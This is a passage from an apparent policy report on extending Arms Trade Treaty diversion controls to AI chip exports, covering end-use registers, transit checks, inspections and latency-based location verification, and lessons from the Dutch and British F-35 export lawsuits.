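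Under this system, an exporter that searched for the number on the forged Burkina Faso certificate would find that it belonged to another sale. The register would not detect a false statement in a genuine entry. Dishonest officials with write access could also make false entries, so exporters should confirm large entries through a second office, such as the importing state's embassy. Many states could adapt fairly easily, since at least 61 ATT parties already report using end-use documents. However, an importing state that wanted chips for its own industry would have little reason to check closely the companies buying them.

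### Following the shipment

Before granting a licence, a state can ask which carrier, means of transport and route will be used. The working group advises officers to consider whether the shipping arrangements are risky and whether controls in the transit and importing countries are reliable. Once the goods leave, the exporting state can track them by satellite, send someone with them, seal the containers and require proof of arrival. It should also work closely with the governments of transit states.

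Transit states have a weak duty under Article 9, which requires them to take "appropriate measures" to regulate transit "where necessary and feasible". Practice varies, and some delegations told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation in March 2026 that they assess transit, trans-shipment or brokering in the same way as exports.

An odd route is a useful warning sign for weapons but less so for chips. A crate of rifles that travels from Europe to South America through West Africa needs an explanation, but servers routinely pass through Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore because companies there build, test and distribute them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that records in five American prosecutions describe Southeast Asian transit points, seemingly legitimate companies and relabelled goods. Of these, relabelling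 is the easiest for a customs officer to detect.

The practical way to catch diversion during delivery is to record serial numbers at every handover. If a warehouse in a transit country repacks 200 servers as ordinary computer parts, the next carrier's records won't match the licence. This fails if smugglers send on empty cases with the right labels, so someone has to open a sample of the cases. Customs officers also need to know which shipments to inspect, because a thousand eight-chip servers weigh about 130 tonnes and Singapore's airport handles around two million tonnes of freight a year.

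A transit state may not recognise a suspicious pattern from its own records. If five ports each handle 200 servers for a different small company, none of them has much reason to worry, although the same person may own all five companies. Delegations at the March meeting wanted states to share more information for this reason. Article 11(3) would let each port's government decline if its laws protected customers' names. A chip treaty should require parties to change such laws, and it should set a deadline for helping:

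> If an exporting Party gives reasons to suspect diversion, a transit Party shall hold the shipment for up to five working days, inspect it, and report the serial numbers and the names of the companies that own and receive it.

Transit hubs would probably resist this clause because they compete on speed. Requiring the exporter to give reasons would protect the hubs from constant requests, and the exporter could also pay for the delay if its suspicion proved wrong.

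None of these measures would stop a barred customer from renting chips that have reached their intended destination. Preventing that depends on the operator's own checks and on the state that hosts the data centre.

### A duty to try or a duty to succeed

Article 11(1) is best read as a duty of effort. States must take measures to prevent diversion, but a diversion doesn't by itself prove that they broke the treaty. The International Court of Justice interpreted the duty to prevent genocide similarly in 2007. It held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it but isn't responsible merely because genocide occurs.

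A chip treaty could set a stricter rule by holding the exporting state responsible whenever someone diverts its chips. Other states would then not need to prove that the exporting state's officials had been careless, which is difficult when the evidence is in that government's own files. The exporting state would also have a reason to do more than collect signatures.

But even a careful exporter would soon break such a rule. Suppose a state licenses 200 large shipments a year and good controls reduce each shipment's chance of diversion to 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without any diversion is only about 13%. Large exporters would refuse to join on those terms. Those that did join would have a reason not to look for diverted chips, since each discovery would prove their breach.

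It would be fairer to demand results only for steps that officials can complete themselves:

> Each Party involved in a transfer of covered chips shall take all reasonable measures to prevent their diversion. An exporting Party shall not authorise a transfer until it has recorded every company due to own or hold the chips during delivery, checked who owns each company, and confirmed the end-use certificate with the authority that issued it. It shall refuse the transfer if a substantial risk of diversion remains after mitigation.

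Under this clause, a state that never contacted the issuing authority would be in breach even if the chips arrived safely, but not one that made every check and was still deceived by a well-prepared shell company. The clause also makes refusal compulsory, whereas Article 11(2) leaves it optional. This change would bring the treaty closer to what the working group already recommends.

"All reasonable measures" would have to depend on a state's resources. Singapore can afford to scan suspicious freight and search company registers abroad, while a small port with two customs officers can't. The ATT has a voluntary fund that helps poorer parties carry out their duties. A chip treaty could pay for such help with a fee on each licence. A fee of 0.1% on the $2.5 billion of technology in the Super Micro case would have raised $2.5 million.

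## Checks after delivery and the response to diversion

Chips delivered to the approved site can later be moved elsewhere, or stay there and be used by an unauthorized customer. The ATT has few rules for the period after delivery, and most of them are voluntary.

### Duties and invitations in the treaty

Under Article 7(7), an exporting state that "becomes aware of new relevant information" after granting an authorisation "is encouraged to reassess" it, after consulting the importing state if appropriate. The paragraph doesn't oblige the exporter to look for new information, so a government can comply with it without ever checking what happened to a shipment.

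Article 11(4) imposes a binding duty on any party that "detects a diversion" of transferred arms, including one where stolen rifles turn up years later. The party "shall take appropriate measures", but it chooses which ones. These "may include" alerting other states, examining the diverted shipment and opening an investigation, though none of those steps is required. The table sorts the provisions by their wording in the treaty.

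| Provision | When it applies | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7(7) | The exporter learns something new | "encouraged to reassess" | Invites |
| Article 11(4) | Any party detects a diversion | "shall take appropriate measures" | Binds, but the state chooses the measures |
| Article 11(5) | At any time | "encouraged to share relevant information", such as smuggling routes and corrupt brokers | Invites |
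| Article 11(6) | A party has dealt with a diversion | "encouraged to report" to the others through the secretariat | Invites |
| Article 12 | A state authorises or makes an export | "shall maintain national records" for at least ten years | Binds exporters; only encourages importers |

Some governments do more than the treaty requires. In March 2026, delegations told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation how they monitor the use of arms after a transfer and how they reassess, suspend or revoke licences when circumstances change. Chile said its own checks after shipment were limited and that it relied on diplomacy and the buyer's assurances. A court can also order a government to reassess a licence, which the treaty only encourages. The Dutch Supreme Court did so in 2025 over a licence for fighter parts.

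The parties created the Diversion Information Exchange Forum in 2020 to share information, and it first met formally in 2022. Parties and signatories discuss actual cases there in private, but none of them is required to present one. Secrecy makes it easier for officials to admit an embarrassing loss, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the forum has helped recover any weapons. A forum for chips would also have to share information between meetings, because a customer can rent a cluster, train a model and leave before officials next meet.

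### Visiting the buyer

In a post-shipment control, the exporting state checks after delivery that the authorised user still has the goods. Germany promoted the practice when it presided over the Arms Trade Treaty's annual Conference of States Parties. Germany's working paper, *Post-Shipment Controls and Coordination* (2022), offered a "toolbox" for states that wanted to start such checks, and the treaty's voluntary guidance of 2023 builds on it.

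Before the sale, the buyer agrees in the end-use certificate to let the exporting state's officials visit. Without that consent, the exporting state has no right to enter another country's armoury. After delivery, it chooses which shipments to check according to risk, so rifles sold to a country beside a war zone take priority over a frigate, which is hard to divert. It then agrees a date with the host government. During the visit, officials compare the weapons' serial numbers with the delivery records, ask the buyer to account for any weapons that are broken, lost or away on operations, and later write a report. If the buyer can't explain a discrepancy, the exporting state can ask for an investigation, hold back later deliveries or refuse the next application.

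SIPRI (2022) reports that only the United States used to carry out checks after delivery, and that more states now do so, though many governments still have concerns. The programmes are small. Germany began a pilot in 2015, made its first visit, to India, in 2017, and had made fewer than a dozen visits by the end of 2020. Sweden's scheme is deliberately narrow. IANSA (2022), a network of groups that campaign against gun violence, reports that the Swedish inspectorate recommended checking only five types of light weapon and their ammunition, and only when state end users hold them. The checks would not cover weapons made in foreign factories under Swedish licence.

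The United States carries out far more checks. BIS conducted about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, but they covered every kind of controlled good, and for years a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the bureau's budget as small and its technology as outdated. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave a gap. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) also points to staff shortages.

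### Counting chips at a fixed site

Chips in a data centre are easier to inspect than an army's weapons because they stay in numbered racks. Inspectors can also check a random sample of serial numbers instead of every chip. If an operator has secretly sold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, a random sample of 50 serial numbers has a 99.5% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has sold only 100, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of doing so, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95%.

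The sample is useful only if the inspectors know which chips should be there. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show what companies have shipped to a buyer over time but not what the buyer holds now, and that its ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover inventories. Operators in BIS's programme of approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A chip treaty should extend that duty to every site above a set size.

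Labels can also be misleading. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled a site with non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China, and put the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on them. During the inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to verify the identity of everyone they meet and test whether the equipment runs. The strongest check is to switch on a sample of chips and verify each one's identity using the cryptographic key stored inside it.

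A chip treaty should allow visits within a day or two of the request, because an operator warned a month ahead can borrow chips from another site. Even good inspections of declared sites can miss violations elsewhere. International nuclear inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect its secret weapons programme. Smuggled chips are similarly unlikely to be in the data centre named on a licence, and the small trading company that ordered them may have closed before anyone visits.

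Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send back a few randomly chosen chips, perhaps to the nearest American embassy, within 24 to 48 hours. This would cause little disruption, since operators already replace failed chips, about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler could return a handful of chips within 48 hours. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, probably rightly ranks such mail-in checks below physical inspections.

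### Measuring distance by response time

A chip can also help to show where it is. The proposal comes mainly from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so:

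> distance from the landmark ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets a valid reply from it in 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, a signal could make the round trip in that time only if the chip were within 600 kilometres. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the maximum distance to 400 kilometres, but a cautious regulator would still use 600 because a smuggler could pay for a faster link.

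A slow reply proves much less. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres of the landmark, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen, and the delay may just be due to a busy network. The regulator can repeat the test or use more landmarks. Each landmark's result gives a circle on the map, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

The method is weakest near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out every site across the border, and the chip may take longer than that just to sign the reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of using satellite links for such sites, which would be more accurate but would probably require the owner to install antennas.

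### How well it works

Network researchers used the same geometry in the 2000s to locate ordinary internet computers, with median errors below 25 kilometres in western Europe and below 100 kilometres in the United States. Tests on AI chips are more recent and smaller. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first.

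*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used public measurement servers to check the claimed locations of rented processors. False locations fell outside the circles. But of the 169 servers that responded, one reported a physically impossible time for its registered position, almost certainly because somebody had registered it in the wrong place. The method discarded that reading as inconsistent with the rest, but with only a few servers, one wrong position could place a chip in the wrong country.

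A smuggler can't defeat the test with only a relay in Johor, because the relay can't sign the number and forwarding it to Shenzhen takes time. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and install it on a computer in Johor, which could then answer in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) tries to prevent this by recognising a processor from its physical behaviour instead of a stored key. The results were accurate, but one of the main experiments used only eight processors, and researchers still need to show that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes. An attacker who took over a landmark could also falsify the times.

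The easiest way to evade a check is to keep the chip off the network, as a buyer in Shenzhen could do. A chip stored in a warehouse can't respond either. A missing response is still a lead, but it may point to a shell company that no longer exists. CSET recommends that one body track where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party run the servers that check the chips. Under a treaty, the exporting states could then at least refuse new supplies to a distributor whose chips repeatedly fail to respond.

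The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing the same research by Brass and Aarne, gives a total of less than $1 million over several years, so the figures are not settled. The highest annual estimate is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case.

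CSET's team also simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare response-time checks with inspections. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a team member says that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks did. The results depend on assumptions about how often smugglers beat each method, which nobody has measured. CSET warns that the shortcomings of response-time checks have received too little attention, and would keep inspections for following up leads. This makes sense, since inspectors can use a chip's failure to respond to decide where to go.

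### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The US Congress is considering whether to make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that every covered chip sent abroad have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

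Response-time checks are one of several mechanisms the department could choose. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an operator could prepare for the visit. The objection is sound, but the department could fix the problem in the regulations.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing and the company didn't comment, so the evidence is one supporter's recollection, although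 Nvidia's own development work makes his account plausible.

The bill is not yet law. It is one of three chip security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but said the company had complied with the rules. If the bill became law in December, the department's deadline would fall in December 2027.

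### Security and privacy

Opponents fear that a channel for checking a chip's location could become a way to attack the chip or switch it off. China's internet regulator, quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), has already summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied building in any backdoor or kill switch.

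Supporters reply that the bill rules these out. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the clause it quotes provides only that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that restricts where a chip works. A manufacturer could still add one. A chip treaty meant to include China should prohibit shutdown features in the location system outright and let experts from several countries examine the code.

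Privacy is a smaller problem for a commercial data centre, because a building that draws 60 megawatts is hard to hide. It matters more to a bank or a government that doesn't want a foreign agency to know which site holds its chips. The measurement is usually too coarse to identify a building, unless the landmark is very close. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter design in which the device measures its own distance from the landmarks and then proves only that it is in a permitted area. This would resolve most of the privacy concern, but it needs more secure hardware than today's chips have.

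### Why location does not reveal use

A chip can stay at its licensed location for years while someone the licence excludes uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. This is a strong argument against relying on location alone, but checking location is still useful because officials can question the operator of a chip in a known building.

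Officials can next check the operator's customer records and compare each customer's declared work with its business. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak because a smuggler can buy a company with the right profile. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a report that more than 8,000 chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A drug company has believable reasons to want AI chips, but someone should have asked where it would put 8,000 of them.

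Records of computing time are harder to explain away. An auditor can estimate a customer's total from the cloud provider's logs:

> operations = chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds used

A customer that rents 1,000 H200s for 90 days and runs them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the provider knows only that the chips ran at between 20% and 60% of peak speed, it can estimate the total at between 1.5 and 4.6 × 10²⁴. With that range, the provider can tell a large training run from a small one, but not whether the run is dangerous.

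Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers submit these totals twice a year and share information to catch customers who split their work. Twice a year is too slow for the biggest customers, because a cluster of 50,000 H200s could begin and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations between two reports. A treaty should require providers to report a customer as soon as its total passes a set level.

### A barred tenant in month 14

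Suppose the ATT's wording covered chips, and a Japanese server maker lawfully exports 2,000 H200s to a cloud company in Chile. Both countries are parties to the treaty. The licence permits commercial cloud services and bars a named foreign weapons institute from using the chips. For the first 13 months, the cloud company's customers are hospitals and banks. In month 14, it rents 800 of the chips to a new firm registered in Uruguay, which the institute secretly owns.

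Because no chip has moved, an inspector would find every serial number in place, and every reply would arrive on time. Whoever checks new customers at the cloud company would be the first person able to notice the tenant, but the ATT puts no duty on companies. Chile would have to act only if it detected a diversion, and a rental isn't a diversion on the narrow reading of the word. Japan could learn of the tenant from a newspaper, reassess the licence and find that all the chips had arrived a year earlier. Revoking the licence would stop further deliveries, but it wouldn't stop the tenant from using the chips already there.

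A binding duty could read:

> A host Party shall require operators to check who owns each customer above the level set in the annex, before service begins and every ninety days afterwards. It shall also require them to report at once any customer the authorisation excludes. The host Party shall order the operator to suspend that customer and shall inform the exporting Party within two working days. The exporting Party shall withhold further deliveries to the operator and decide within thirty days whether to maintain, amend or revoke the authorisation.

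| Task | Under the ATT's words | Under the binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the tenant | Nobody in particular | The operator |
| Report it | Chile, if it considers an alert appropriate | The operator to Chile, then Chile to Japan |
| Suspend | Nobody has to | Chile stops the tenant's access; Japan stops deliveries |
| Reassess | Japan, if it chooses | Japan, within thirty days |
| Repair the harm | Chile or Japan, by "appropriate measures", if it detects a diversion | Japan sets new conditions or revokes; Chile enforces them |

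If the shell company fools the first ownership check and the operator discovers the truth at the second, the tenant will have had 90 days of access to the chips. At 40% of peak speed, 800 chips would complete about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, compared with 10²⁵ over a full year. For the largest customers, a monthly check would be worth the extra paperwork.

Some suspensions will be mistaken, because ownership records are often wrong or out of date. The clause limits the damage by cutting off only one customer while the hospitals and banks keep working, but the treaty should also give the suspended customer a hearing within days. Japan should normally let an operator that reported promptly keep its licence, because otherwise operators would have a reason not to report.

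Repairing the damage from a diversion is the hardest task. Chile can make the operator preserve its logs and delete the tenant's files, and Uruguay, if it is also a party to the treaty, can investigate the shell company. But the institute may have copied its model elsewhere in the first week. The logs should therefore record large data transfers, so that investigators can at least tell the other parties that a model was probably copied out and where it was sent.

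## Who reviews the exporting state's decision

The ATT leaves each exporting state to judge its own exports, and the treaty's secretariat can't demand a licensing file. Article 19 lets parties take a dispute to arbitration or a court, but only if both sides agree. Someone who thinks a government has wrongly approved a sale can sue in that country's courts, look for evidence in its public reports, or try to have the sale discussed when the parties meet.

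Two lawsuits over parts for the F-35 fighter show how far courts will go in reviewing export decisions. The Netherlands and Britain are among the eight partner countries, led by the United States, that build and maintain the aircraft, and Israel is a customer. The Dutch and British governments had to decide whether to keep supplying parts that could reach Israel during the war in Gaza. Their courts reached different results, mainly because their domestic laws differ.

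### The Dutch case

The Netherlands hosts one of three regional warehouses for F-35 spares. The United States owns the parts until they are installed in an aircraft. In 2016 the Dutch government issued a general licence with no end date, so the warehouse could send parts to Israel without a separate licence for each delivery. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the trade minister reviewed the licence and let the exports continue. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued.

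They lost in December 2023 but won on appeal two months later. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) ordered the state to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel within seven days. It applied the EU's clear-risk test for serious violations of humanitarian law. The judges relied on the scale of the destruction, on reports by UN experts and Amnesty International, and on interviews with Israeli pilots. Because the test concerns future use, they didn't have to find any particular attack unlawful. It also didn't matter whether the F-35s had dropped bombs or only supported ground troops.

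The court found that the minister had considered whether anyone had established that Israel was violating the law, when she should have considered whether there was a clear risk of violations. There was no written record of the decision, so the judges had to reconstruct her reasoning from what the state's lawyers told them. She had also taken into account relations with Israel and the United States, which the court held could not outweigh a clear risk. The state argued that the United States would supply the parts from somewhere else. The court answered that other countries had their own legal obligations, and that the claimants still had an interest in stopping an unlawful Dutch export.

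The judgment is weak evidence of what the ATT means. The court assumed that the treaty's "overriding risk" meant the same as the EU's "clear risk", because the EU had adjusted its rules to the treaty and neither side had argued that the two terms differed.

The state appealed. *Advocate General's recommendation to Supreme Court* (Dutch Supreme Court, 2024) summarises the advice of the court's independent adviser, who thought the judges could uphold the ban. The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) instead overturned the judgment. It held that a minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but doesn't have to. A minister who does reassess it must apply the clear-risk test and stop the exports if there is a clear risk. But the court found that the appeal judges should have left that assessment to the minister. It gave the minister six weeks to decide again and said the claimants could challenge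 the new decision.

Only part of the ruling concerns the ATT. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders (2025) explain in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* that the court held that Article 7(7) encourages reassessment without requiring it. The duty to apply the clear-risk test came from EU rules, which bind Dutch ministers through a national decree. The decree forbids licences that would conflict with the Netherlands' international obligations. The court held that the decree also protects people at risk from the weapons, so organisations acting on their behalf could rely on it.

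In Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025), the legal scholars Joop Voetelink and Marten Zwanenburg accept the court's restraint but criticise its reading of the treaty. They think the court gave too much weight to the treaty's wording and too little to its purpose, and should have considered the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Their criticism is reasonable, but drafters can't rely on judges to read "encouraged" as "required". The ruling also gives a minister a reason to avoid reassessing a licence, since the test applies only once a reassessment begins. A binding duty to reassess, such as the thirty-day one already proposed for chips, would remove that reason.

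Exports to Israel didn't resume. After the 2024 judgment, the minister had amended the licence to exclude Israel, and the exclusion stayed in force during the reassessment. According to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the cabinet kept the exclusion because it thought one month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire in Gaza would last. It promised another reassessment within six months. According to PAX's *Crucial victory*, the Netherlands has exported no F-35 parts directly to Israel since 12 February 2024.

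F-35 parts can still reach Israel indirectly. In July 2024 the three organisations went back to court because the Netherlands was still sending parts to countries such as the United States, which could pass them on. Al-Monitor's *Dutch court rejects NGOs' demand for further ban on F-35 exports* (2024) reports that the judges didn't dispute that the parts could reach Israel. But they held that the ban covered only direct deliveries, according to NL Times' *Dutch State didn't violate F-35 supply ban to Israel* (2024). The government's later reassessment didn't cover exports to other countries either.

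A broader lawsuit by ten organisations to stop all Dutch arms exports to Israel also failed. DutchNews.nl's *Court throws out lawsuit aiming to stop arms exports to Israel* (2025) reports that the appeal court found a risk of genocide plausible but held that judges should not, in principle, tell the state which measures to take.

### The British case

The High Court's *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) describes how the British government suspended licences in September 2024 for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. The foreign secretary had found that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law, and he advised that a clear risk of serious violations was "the only conclusion available to him". But the government exempted F-35 components from the suspension unless it could identify them as going to Israel. Britain is the second-largest supplier of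 these components after the United States. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption.

British companies send components to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to a global pool of spares. Officials advised that they generally couldn't determine who would end up with a part from the pool. The defence secretary said that Britain couldn't stop supplying Israel without affecting the whole programme, and that disrupting the programme would damage international peace and security. The judges saw the detailed reasons in secret evidence.

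In June 2025 the High Court refused Al-Haq permission to bring its claim. The judges said they couldn't rule on whether the exports complied with the ATT, because Parliament had not made the treaty part of domestic law. The government's published licensing criteria rule out licences that would be inconsistent with the treaty, but the statement introducing them allowed ministers to announce special measures. The court found that the minister had used this freedom to act outside the criteria.

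In *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November. The judges accepted the finding that the minister had set the criteria aside, which was enough to defeat the claim. They did not decide whether they agreed with the High Court about judges' power to interpret the treaty. They noted that lawyers should not normally cite a refusal of permission in later cases, so the judgment has little value as a precedent.

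Neither British court decided what Articles 6 and 7 mean, though the High Court recorded the arguments. The government argued that Article 6 requires actual knowledge, while Al-Haq argued that constructive knowledge is enough. On Article 7, the government said that the immediate danger of disrupting the F-35 programme outweighed the possibility that Israel would misuse British parts.

| Court | Ruling on the ATT | What decided the case | Result |
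|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague Court of Appeal, February 2024 | Assumed that its threshold matched the EU's | The EU's clear-risk test, applied through Dutch law | Direct exports to Israel had to stop |
| Dutch Supreme Court, October 2025 | Article 7(7) doesn't require reassessment | EU and Dutch law, and judicial restraint | The minister had to decide again |
| High Court, June 2025 | None on Articles 6 and 7 | British constitutional and administrative law | Claim refused |
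| Court of Appeal, November 2025 | None | The minister had set the criteria aside | Appeal refused |

The difference between the two countries suggests a simple rule for a chip treaty:

> Each Party shall make the refusal rules of this treaty binding in its domestic law. It shall allow its courts to decide whether an authorisation complies with them.

Ministers could still assess the facts, as the Dutch Supreme Court requires, but they couldn't avoid the test by announcing an exception. Some governments would object to letting judges review security decisions. They might accept review more readily if a court could only send a decision back, not issue or cancel a licence itself.

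### The International Court of Justice

A state can avoid the limits of domestic law by suing another state in an international court. Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice over German support for Israel. On 30 April 2024, the court issued an order on provisional measures, which are urgent steps it can order before it decides a case.

Al-Haq argued in London that this order and others in South Africa's case against Israel showed that the court had already found a serious risk of genocide. It also cited the German case to support a duty to make other states respect the Geneva Conventions. The British government disputed both points and said that the court had not needed to decide the second. The High Court called the effect of these orders "hotly disputed" and did not settle it. In the judges' summary, Al-Haq used the German case to interpret other treaties, so it gives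 drafters little help with the wording of the ATT.

### Why shared parts matter for chips

A cloud provider's customers share a pool of chips that may come from several exporting countries, so an exporting state may not know whether a particular customer is using the chips it licensed for export.

But it can often be nearly certain that the customer is using some of the exporting state's chips. Suppose 40% of a provider's eight-chip servers came from Japan, and the provider picks 20 servers at random to rent to a customer that the Japanese licence excludes. The chance that none of the 20 came from Japan is about one in 27,000, so Japan couldn't plausibly claim that the customer was using only other countries' chips.

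The two F-35 cases also show that control is easiest where the destination of each delivery is known. Britain sends parts into the pool and usually can't trace them afterwards. The Dutch warehouse sends parts out of the pool to known destinations, so the Dutch government could block deliveries to Israel. A country that exports chips is in Britain's position, while the cloud provider and the state that hosts it are in the Dutch position. This is another reason to give the host state the first duty to check customers. But its checks could have a gap like the one in the Dutch ban, because a barred customer could rent through a reseller in another country. The host state would have to look for the final user, not just the first company on the contract.

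Britain's government also said that it couldn't exclude one customer without harming the rest. The High Court accepted that Britain couldn't order its partners to stop supplying Israel and had no realistic chance of persuading them. Gulf Daily News' *Court rejects NGO's challenge over F-35 parts to Israel* quotes the judges as describing a "blunt choice" between accepting the exemption and leaving the programme. The Hague Court of Appeal, by contrast, found that the Dutch state had not shown that it was impossible to stop deliveries to Israel while supplying everyone else.

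Cloud providers can usually cut off one customer without affecting others. They might give up that ability by contract, however, for example if several governments paid for a shared data centre and promised each other uninterrupted access. A treaty should deal with this before the chips arrive:

> A Party shall not authorise a transfer of covered chips to a shared pool unless the operator has the technical means and the legal right to exclude any one customer. Each Party that supplies the pool shall treat every customer above the level in the annex as a user of its chips.

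The second sentence could make five exporting states investigate the same customer. They could instead let the largest supplier lead and allow the others to object. A state that supplied 2% of the chips might still resent being responsible for every large customer, but if the suppliers weren't all responsible, each could blame the others.

Alliance interests are harder to write rules for, because refusing an ally has real drawbacks. The Dutch state secretary for foreign affairs, de Vries, told parliament that others might now see the Netherlands as a less reliable partner. Governments would make the same argument about chips for an ally's military cloud. If the treaty allowed them to weigh an alliance against any risk, they could approve almost any export to an ally. If they insisted on a security exception, it should at least be public, expire after six months and leave the absolute prohibitions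 in place.

### Reports and conferences

Article 13 of the ATT requires each party to report once on the laws and other measures it has adopted to implement the treaty, and every year on its arms exports and imports. Parties may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Over the treaty's first decade, reporting has declined and parties have become less active in its meetings.

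Even a complete set of annual reports would be of limited use for checking licences. States don't have to explain why they approved an export. The reporting duty also covers only the eight categories of arms, so neither Britain nor the Netherlands had to report its exports of F-35 parts.

A chip treaty should require states to report total computing power by destination, how many exports they refused, and why. Annual reports would be too slow for the largest sales. If a state approved a cluster of 50,000 H200s in January and reported it the following May, the buyer could have finished several training runs of 10²⁶ operations before anyone else learned of the sale.

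The parties to the ATT also meet every year, but before 2024 they rarely discussed the legality of particular transfers. A few states mentioned arms used by Venezuela in 2017, in Yemen in 2020, and in Ukraine, Gaza and the West Bank in 2022. None of these statements led to a decision or an inquiry.

That began to change in February 2024, when the State of Palestine and Control Arms asked for a session on arms transfers and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. For the first time in the treaty's formal meetings, participants exchanged specific information about transfers connected to an active conflict. They had too little time for a sustained discussion, partly because the parties had recently halved the working groups' meeting time. In the next annual cycle, they discussed how International Court of Justice rulings should affect decisions under Articles 6 and 7, but they took no further action.

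The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation reports that some delegations asked in March 2026 for more openness about how states make decisions. There was also a proposal for measurable indicators of how well parties apply the treaty, such as whether they document their decisions and identify high-risk transfers. None of the three documents that the group's chair prepared for the annual conference, scheduled for 24–28 August 2026 in Geneva, was about reviewing individual licences. Two were about guidance on gender-based violence, and the third was about cooperation between government agencies.

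These discussions can still embarrass a government, and they let smaller states ask questions, but a government can decline to answer. For chips, the parties should have to answer written questions about large exports within a fixed period, even if some answers remain confidential.

### Whether assessment legitimises exports

Like export conditions, risk assessment may make exports look more legitimate without changing many decisions. The British case gives this criticism some support. The High Court praised officials for the care they took in assessing Israel's compliance with humanitarian law. But the Court of Appeal accepted that the government could rationally consider the F-35 programme more important, whatever the risk. On that view, a more alarming assessment would not have stopped the exports. Al-Haq had tried to challenge how officials assessed the risk, but an earlier judge did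 not let that part of the claim proceed.

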